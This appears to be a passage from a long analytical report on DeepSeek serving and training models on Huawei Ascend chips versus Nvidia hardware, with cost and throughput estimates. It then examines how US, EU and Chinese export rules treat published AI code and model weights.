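At these speeds, a 1,000-token answer takes about 7.5 seconds on Ascend and 4.4 on the rival. Many users would accept either. The speeds were measured on real traffic and are much higher than the one or two tokens per second that AMD's chip reached on V4's launch day.

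DeepSeek calculated the revenue figures by applying its off-peak prices to the tokens each card handled, so they show how much work each card did, but not which is cheaper to use. An Ascend card brings in 37 per cent as much revenue as its rival, so it is cheaper for the same work only if it costs less than 37 per cent as much per hour. If the rival cost $3 an hour, the Ascend would have to cost less than $1.11. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that DeepSeek left out the price of the chips, the energy they use and the cost of running them, so nobody can make this comparison from its data.

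Deutsche Bank has estimated that DeepSeek keeps about 80 per cent of its revenue from V4.1-Flash on Ascend after the direct costs of serving, according to World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. The bank warned that DeepSeek may pay Huawei less than other customers do. Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that Ascend is more profitable than Nvidia. Ascend's revenue of 118 yuan per card-hour is about $17.60, so an 80 per cent margin implies costs of about $3.50. The Nvidia card earned $47.50 per card-hour and would have a higher margin than the Ascend if it cost less than $9.50 to run.

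DeepSeek's actual margin across its whole business was 44.6 per cent from January to July 2026, according to figures from The Information that World Journal's *中國算力助攻 AI大模型獲利爆發* cites. That figure covers other models, chips and months, but it suggests that a calculation from list prices can overstate a company's profitability.

The traffic in the comparison probably suited the Ascend, which is weakest at prefill. Prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, but 97.2 per cent of the input came from a cache, leaving only about 2,700 tokens of an average prompt to process. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports 26,030 prompt tokens per second for each Ascend card and 77,740 for each Blackwell card. Without the cache, an average prompt would occupy one Ascend card for 3.8 seconds and one Blackwell card for 1.3.

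Decode depends more on memory speed, where the gap is smaller. The 950DT can read 4 terabytes per second, half the GB200's rate. In production it generated about 42 per cent as many tokens per card as the GB200, World Journal reports, but it answered each user more slowly, which lets a chip serve larger batches. TecnoAndroid puts the figure at about 30 per cent when both chips serve users at the same speed.

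DeepSeek supplied all the production data, which cover only about two hours. It also has an interest in the result, since it developed the software with Huawei and plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips. An outsider could test the kernels, but the public code still runs only offline and lacks the full service's cache and load-balancing systems, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. The few companies that have the chips can learn from the engineering in the release, but everyone else has little means of reproducing the headline figures.

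### What a software gain is worth in chips

TecnoAndroid reports that decoding on the Ascend 950DT rose from 2,469 tokens per second per card to about 6,800, a factor of 2.75, with slightly faster answers for each user. DeepSeek had improved its kernels and spread the experts over 64 cards instead of 32. Part of the gain may come from the hardware, because the wider layout uses Huawei's optical connections between chips.

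Suppose that all of it came from software, and that a company has to generate a million tokens per second. It would have needed about 405 cards before the improvement and would need 147 after it. In general, if software makes each chip g times as fast, N chips do the work of g × N, so the software is worth

(g − 1) × N

extra chips. For the 160,000 that DeepSeek plans to install, a gain of 2.75 is worth another 280,000, as long as they do nothing but decode.

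That calculation leaves out Nvidia's competing chips. If the improved Ascend runs at 30 per cent of a GB200's speed, a GB200 produces about 22,700 tokens per second. The number of Ascends needed to match a GB200 depends on the software each chip runs.

| Ascend software | GB200 software | Ascends needed to match one GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | Current | 9.2 |
| After | Current | 3.3 |
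| After | 1.7 times as fast | 5.7 |
| After | 2.75 times as fast | 9.2 |

If both chips gain by the same factor, the Ascend's relative position does not change. The third row uses a real measurement from a different chip. Shan and colleagues found that software alone made Nvidia's B200 about 1.7 times as productive on V4-Pro in the six weeks after the model's release. On the B300, they measured a threefold improvement in less than a week and credited much of it to a new kernel in DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's library. DeepSeek's open code can therefore either widen or narrow Nvidia's lead.

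Ascend may still have more room to improve because its software is younger, and engineers usually find the largest savings early, as AMD's did. Nvidia's engine stopped getting faster on the older H200 once it neared that chip's limit. Better software could bring Ascend closer to its hardware's limit but not past it, and that hardware has half the memory speed of a GB200 and far less than half its arithmetic speed.

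Whether the rival's progress matters depends on the purpose of the controls. A Chinese company serving its customers benefits from needing 147 cards instead of 405, regardless of what happens in America. But if the controls are meant to keep American developers ahead, only the ratio between the two sides matters, and software that everyone can download changes that ratio much less.

### Training on Ascend

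The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese labs still train mostly on Nvidia's chips and use domestic ones to run the finished models. The South China Morning Post reported much the same when DeepSeek's V4 came out. DeepSeek had earlier gone back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend only for serving, according to Luke James of Tom's Hardware. Huawei says its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4.

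Training is harder for Ascend than decode because it depends far more on arithmetic. TecnoAndroid gives the 950DT's peak as 1,034 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which suggests somewhat over 500 trillion at 16 bits, compared with 2,250 trillion for the GB300s that trained Beam. At the same MFU, Reflection would have needed more than 25,000 Ascends instead of 6,144 GPUs to finish in the same time. If each chip failed as often as Reflection's did, the run would have stopped more than 400 times instead of 103. Better recovery code would help with the failures, but DeepSeek's Ascend libraries do not include any.

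The best evidence of large models training on Ascend comes from the later stages of training. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), researchers updated all the weights of V4-Flash and V4-Pro on an Ascend cluster. They continued pretraining the models on material about operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, and then fine-tuned them. Training was stable, and both models got better at turning operations research problems into equations. The project shows that an Ascend cluster can hold and update a model of more than a trillion parameters.

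It offers little evidence about pretraining, which takes far more computation. Post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.79 million GPU-hours DeepSeek used to train V3. James was also sceptical when a Huawei-led team in Shenzhen claimed to have post-trained the V4 models on about 1,000 older Ascend 910C chips. He complained that the claim came without benchmarks, the run's length or efficiency, or a comparison with Nvidia's hardware.

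Smaller experiments are more informative about speed. *Efficient Scaling of LLM Training with Flexible Context Parallelism* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a new way to divide texts among 64 Ascend 910Cs. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of a text's length, so one text of 8,000 tokens needs eight times as much as eight texts of 1,000 tokens each. If one group of chips gets the long text and another the short ones, the second group finishes early and has to wait for the first.

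The FCP program estimates how long each text will take and forms new groups of chips for every micro-batch. A text that needs five chips gets five, whereas some earlier methods would round up to eight because they use only powers of two. The server's ordinary processors plan the next batch while the Ascends compute the current one, so planning adds almost no time. On average, FCP was up to 1.46 times as fast as the public frameworks it was compared with, and it reached 2.24 times on extremely uneven batches.

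FCP is an add-on to Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and one of its developers works at Huawei. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025) presents a Huawei serving engine built on vLLM. American open code has thus helped make Ascend usable for both training and serving. But FCP's method does not depend on the chip, so owners of Nvidia GPUs can adopt it too. A test on 64 chips is also too small to reveal the failures that dominate a large run.

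### Do the controls still bind?

In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that it took four Huawei cards to replace one of Nvidia's and that Huawei was about two years behind, OhmyNews reports. He added that DeepSeek would accept much higher prices and use software to close the gap. On this view, a company that can afford enough of the weaker chips loses little besides money.

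Huawei makes up for slower chips by using more of them. Tan compares its CloudMatrix, which joins 384 Ascend chips, with Nvidia's rack of 72 GPUs. The Huawei system has a peak of 300 petaFLOP/s, compared with 180 for Nvidia's, but it uses more than five times as many chips. Communication code such as DeepEP-Ascend is more valuable in such a system because data has to cross more links.

Open code also lets other companies benefit from DeepSeek's work. Deutsche Bank puts the serving margins of two Chinese rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, at about 30 per cent and thinks both could gain. The analyst Liu Dingding told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that small teams no longer had to start low-level optimization from scratch. If more of them use Ascend, Huawei gets more customers who find faults and improve the software. JPMorgan expects Chinese chips to meet about 80 per cent of the country's AI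 infrastructure needs by 2028, up from about 40 per cent in 2025.

Reliable supply may matter more to these companies than speed. According to Mint, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that even with less advanced technology, "at least we have something". Jordamøn argues that Chinese planners learned from Washington's repeated policy changes not to depend on American chips, even when they could buy them. If so, the controls helped create the demand that now pays for Ascend's software.

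The opposing argument is that software adds little when chips are scarce, because its benefit comes from getting more work out of each chip. Liang himself told the investors that the only problem with China's chips was how many its factories could make. US restrictions on chipmaking equipment have limited Huawei's output, according to Geo News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). When DeepSeek launched V4, it said V4-Pro was priced at up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because high-end computing power was scarce.

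Tom's Hardware reported in May that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026 and that this would fall short of demand. By Liang's ratio, that many chips would do the work of fewer than 190,000 Nvidia cards. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes the chips without the most advanced lithography machines and gets fewer usable chips from each wafer than its Taiwanese competitor TSMC.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, and Chinese suppliers still struggle to make them. TecnoAndroid cites industry estimates that this limits the whole Ascend 950 series to a few hundred thousand chips in 2026, which would be too few to meet Huawei's target. Goldman Sachs notes that Huawei has designed its own memory but has not yet proved it can produce it in volume. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers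 that components were scarce. Shortages therefore look like a more immediate problem than kernels. The price rise also weakens any estimate of DeepSeek's margin that assumes the old price.

Open software has made Ascend good enough for one very capable company to serve a model it designed with the chip in mind, at a little over a third of the rival's output per card. That is a real change from 2025, and the published code should shorten the same work for others. But open software has not removed the limits on how many chips China can make, and nobody has shown that a frontier-class model can be pretrained on Ascend alone. Huawei said in September that it expected its systems to be widely used for training in 2027. A documented pretraining run on thousands of Ascends, with its MFU, failures and loss curve, would test that forecast far better than more serving figures.

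## How export law treats published code

US export rules bar Nvidia's fastest chips from China, but they have long excluded software that its owner has published. Anyone in China can therefore download Nvidia's Megatron-LM framework. Even Huawei, which the Commerce Department has restricted by name since 2019, can build on Megatron-LM and vLLM without a licence.

### What counts as published

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and "technology" (roughly, the information needed to develop, make or use a product). BIS's *Part 734* makes almost everything of US origin "subject to the EAR", wherever in the world it is. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

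Section 734.3 excludes some software and information from the EAR, including published material, the results of fundamental research, and work on technical standards. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified software as published when its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. Published software is then exempt from all of the EAR's licence requirements, including those for sending software to named companies such as Huawei.

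Software can be free to download without counting as "published" under the EAR. Nvidia lets anyone download CUDA but limits who may redistribute it, so a strict reading would leave CUDA subject to the EAR. BIS may read the term more loosely. Its *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives free apps posted online as a common example of publicly available items, and the licences for such apps often forbid copying too. This doubt doesn't apply to Megatron-LM, vLLM and DeepEP, because their licences let anyone redistribute the code.

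The EAR's exclusion for published software has two exceptions. Encryption source code leaves the EAR only if it meets extra conditions, and a file that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun frame stays subject to the EAR even after someone posts it online. BIS narrowed the exclusion in 2020 by adding the rule on gun files. Part 734 sets out how much of its legal authority BIS has chosen to use, which leaves open whether it could add a third exception for AI code.

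### Three ways to pass on a framework

If an American company writes a framework for training on 100,000 GPUs and posts the code for everyone, it needs no export licence, and a Chinese company that wants the code may download it.

Code that a company shares privately instead of publishing is still subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Software from fundamental research also loses its exclusion from the EAR if the company decides to keep it proprietary. The company might still not need a licence. The control list kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly covers software for designing or making controlled products, such as advanced chips. A program for training models on those chips would probably fall into a residual category called EAR99, which exporters can usually send to China freely. They need a licence to send it to companies on BIS's Entity List,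 which include Huawei and, since January 2025, Zhipu AI, or to anyone for certain military uses. Showing unpublished source code to a Chinese citizen in California also counts as an export to China.

Third, an American engineer might help the Chinese company use code that is already public. She releases no controlled technology if she explains only what anyone could read, but telling the company about her employer's unpublished methods can be an export. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also defined a release of technology to include applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience" acquired in the United States. BIS dropped that wording when it rewrote the definition in 2016.

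Even when Americans transfer no controlled items, other rules restrict their support for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, military intelligence, and advanced chip production in China. In May 2025, BIS warned that these rules could also apply to someone who helps train an AI model for a Chinese organisation knowing the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An engineer who tunes Megatron-LM for a Chinese shopping site would normally need no licence.

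The American company may therefore need a licence to give its framework to Huawei alone, but not to publish it for everyone, including Huawei. This makes sense for code that is already public, since a licence requirement would not keep it from anybody. It is harder to justify for code that is still private, because publishing it would give Huawei access.

### What the encryption cases decided

Two court cases from the 1990s explain why the government might struggle to control publication. The United States then treated strong encryption software as a munition. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written, and he sued in 1995. In 1996 the government moved encryption software from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001).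 Commerce still required a licence and refused to apply the usual exclusion for published software.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security still exempts printed books of encryption source code from the Export Administration Regulations, but the same code in electronic form may be subject to them. In 1997, volunteers in Europe used this exemption to rebuild PGP, an American encryption program, by scanning its printed source code.

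In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression. Making him get permission before publishing was therefore a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow, and the licensing system lacked firm deadlines and adequate review by judges. The majority did not hold that all software is speech. Its opinion lost its force that September, when the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and a lower court dismissed the case in 2003.

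Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In his case, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government may regulate code for what it does when run, but must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it without limiting much more speech than necessary. The court didn't decide whether the export rules were constitutional, because they had changed, and it sent the case back to the lower court.

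A training framework would probably count as speech under *Junger*, since engineers read and discuss its source code, but the government could still regulate it. Neither case involved model weights, which people cannot read the way they read source code. The Supreme Court has not settled how far the First Amendment protects software.

The government's loosening of its encryption export rules has outlasted both rulings. BIS now exempts publicly available encryption source code from the EAR, on the condition that it is notified. Since 2021, that condition has applied only to code that uses non-standard cryptography.

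### The control on model weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of chips and, for the first time, of model weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times what Beam required. BIS did not think any existing model qualified. Exporters of such weights would have needed a licence for every country, and BIS would by default have refused licences for countries outside a short list of allies.

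The rule exempted published weights, using the same definition of "published" as for software. BIS reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one, so each larger open release would have reduced what the rule covered. For example, if someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have been controlled. The new category did not necessarily include a model's architecture or supporting code, so it would have done little to stop a company from sharing its training framework.

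Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule effective on 19 November formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and removed the control on weights, along with a provision that had extended it to some models trained abroad. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in place. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* pointed out in July 2026 that officials could still revive the control on weights without a new rulemaking.

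### Controls on access in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two closed models by sending Anthropic an unpublished letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Commerce later lifted the controls, and access began returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

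The letter worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. Nvidia could not withdraw Megatron-LM in the same way, because thousands of people already have copies. Commerce might send such a letter to a company before it published new code, but that would raise the same prior restraint question as Bernstein's case.

November's rule instead restricts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recalls. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12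 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, that is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

so the limit is equal to about 760 H100s.

Below this limit, good software can shorten a training run. Training a model like Trinity Large takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so 760 H100s would need about 100 days at 20 per cent model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) but only 50 days at 40 per cent. A Chinese company renting 760 H100s could use any public framework to raise its MFU.

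The November rule also covers software and technology "associated" with advanced chips, but the licence requirements apply only to items subject to the EAR, so published code remains uncontrolled. Holland & Knight's list of the main changes includes no change to the definition of "published".

### Proposals to restrict collaboration

Some members of Congress have wanted to go further. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban AI imports from China and AI exports to it. The bill would also stop Americans from doing AI research in China or with certain Chinese organisations. According to news reports, someone who downloaded a DeepSeek model might face up to 20 years in prison if it became law. The bill went to committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

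Hawley's bill would affect American labs as well as Chinese ones. Nvidia uses DeepSeek's DeepEP in Megatron Core, and vLLM and SGLang depend on several of DeepSeek's kernels. Under a broad ban on importing Chinese AI technology, American companies would have to replace this code or show that the ban did not cover it.

A comparable case in chip design is RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out, begun at Berkeley in 2010. Anyone may design a chip that uses it without paying for a licence, and Chinese companies have invested heavily in it. In 2023, members of Congress from both parties urged the Commerce Department to restrict American work on RISC-V with China. One suggestion was to require Americans to get an export licence before collaborating with Chinese organisations on the standard. Because the standard was already public, the licence requirement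 would have controlled people's work on it rather than access to the text.

Commerce said in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks but had to avoid harming American companies that took part in international standards groups. It has not adopted the proposed licence requirement. The foundation that manages RISC-V had moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because some members worried about American trade restrictions. The move shows how an open project may react to the possibility of controls, although Americans' conduct remained subject to US law. The PyTorch Foundation, which has members in many countries, could face similar pressure if Congress tried to license contributions to training frameworks.

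### The order against DeepSeek

Rules on what a government may use, such as the ban on DeepSeek's products in civilian federal agencies, are separate from export controls. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, the head of the Department of Homeland Security signed the ban on 24 July 2026 under a 2018 supply-chain security law, and the department made it public on 19 October. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* notes that private citizens may still download and run DeepSeek's models.

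It is unclear how the order affects DeepSeek's infrastructure code. The official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, covers all products developed by DeepSeek, plus other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Read literally, this might require an agency to remove a copy of vLLM that included DeepGEMM, even if the agency used vLLM only to run an American model.

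The department's reasons do not support such a broad reading. It was worried about user data going to servers in China, flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and possible malware in the models. An agency running DeepGEMM on its own machines doesn't send prompts to DeepSeek, and its engineers can inspect the source code. They would still have to check it for security flaws, as they would any other code. Agencies can ask for exceptions, but a clear statement of whether the order covers open libraries would be more useful to the companies that build on them.

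### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, so it mostly does not cover a training framework on its own. However, companies that supply tools or components for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must agree in writing to give the system's developer the information and technical help it needs to comply. Article 25 exempts suppliers of tools and components, other than general-purpose models, that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence. Meta therefore does not owe this help to European companies that build hiring systems with PyTorch.

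The EU AI Act gives developers of open models a narrower exemption than it gives developers of the code used to train them. Open-model developers can skip some documentation unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's export rules on published software are close to America's. They exempt software "in the public domain", meaning software that people can obtain without limits on passing it on. Copyright alone does not remove the exemption. Both systems draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 countries on arms and dual-use goods.

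China also requires licences to export technologies listed in an official catalogue. In August 2020, three weeks after President Trump acted against TikTok, Beijing added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale of the app. China does not appear to require a licence for publishing training frameworks or inference engines, and DeepSeek, Huawei and ByteDance have all released such code. But Beijing could change its policy quickly, as it did with recommendation algorithms, and American developers would then lose access to new versions of code they rely on.

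### The case for controlling code

The best argument for export controls applies to only a small part of this software. The US government already limits the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so it has some reason to object when an American company helps them get more from each chip. Software for clusters of 100,000 GPUs is of little use to students or small research groups, so keeping it private would do little harm to science. A rule could cover only code that was still unpublished, was useful mainly at very large scale, and had no public equivalent. NCCLX might have met those conditions before Meta released it.

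Even that rule would be hard to enforce for long. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but a single leak would make a program permanently available. Engineers could also rebuild much of a system from a detailed paper, and coding agents are making this easier. The government would then have to restrict papers as well, which would be much harder to defend in court than restricting code because a computer can't run a paper.

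Open projects have contributors in many countries. vLLM had almost 2,000 contributors by December 2025. If sharing unfinished work with a Chinese contributor required a licence, maintainers would have to find out who each person was and where they worked before discussing a change. Some would probably move the project abroad or stop accepting American contributions. Publishing every draft immediately would keep the work outside today's rules, but a law aimed at collaboration itself would still apply.

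Controls would also restrict American companies but not their foreign rivals. If Meta had to withhold its tools while DeepSeek and Huawei kept publishing theirs, developers elsewhere would have more reason to build on Chinese code. Nvidia would lose improvements contributed by users abroad, and American researchers would have fewer tools.

These objections are decisive for ordinary frameworks such as Megatron-LM and TorchTitan, because the code is already widely available and has several substitutes. They are weaker for the newest code written for the largest clusters, where withholding a release might delay a rival by some months. A company can withhold its code without any new law, as ByteDance did with most of MegaScale.

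To restrict publication of this code, the government would need to show that the restriction would actually delay Chinese developers. Under the test in *Junger*, a court would probably ask for evidence such as how much time a Chinese developer saved by using NCCLX or another American release, which nobody has measured.
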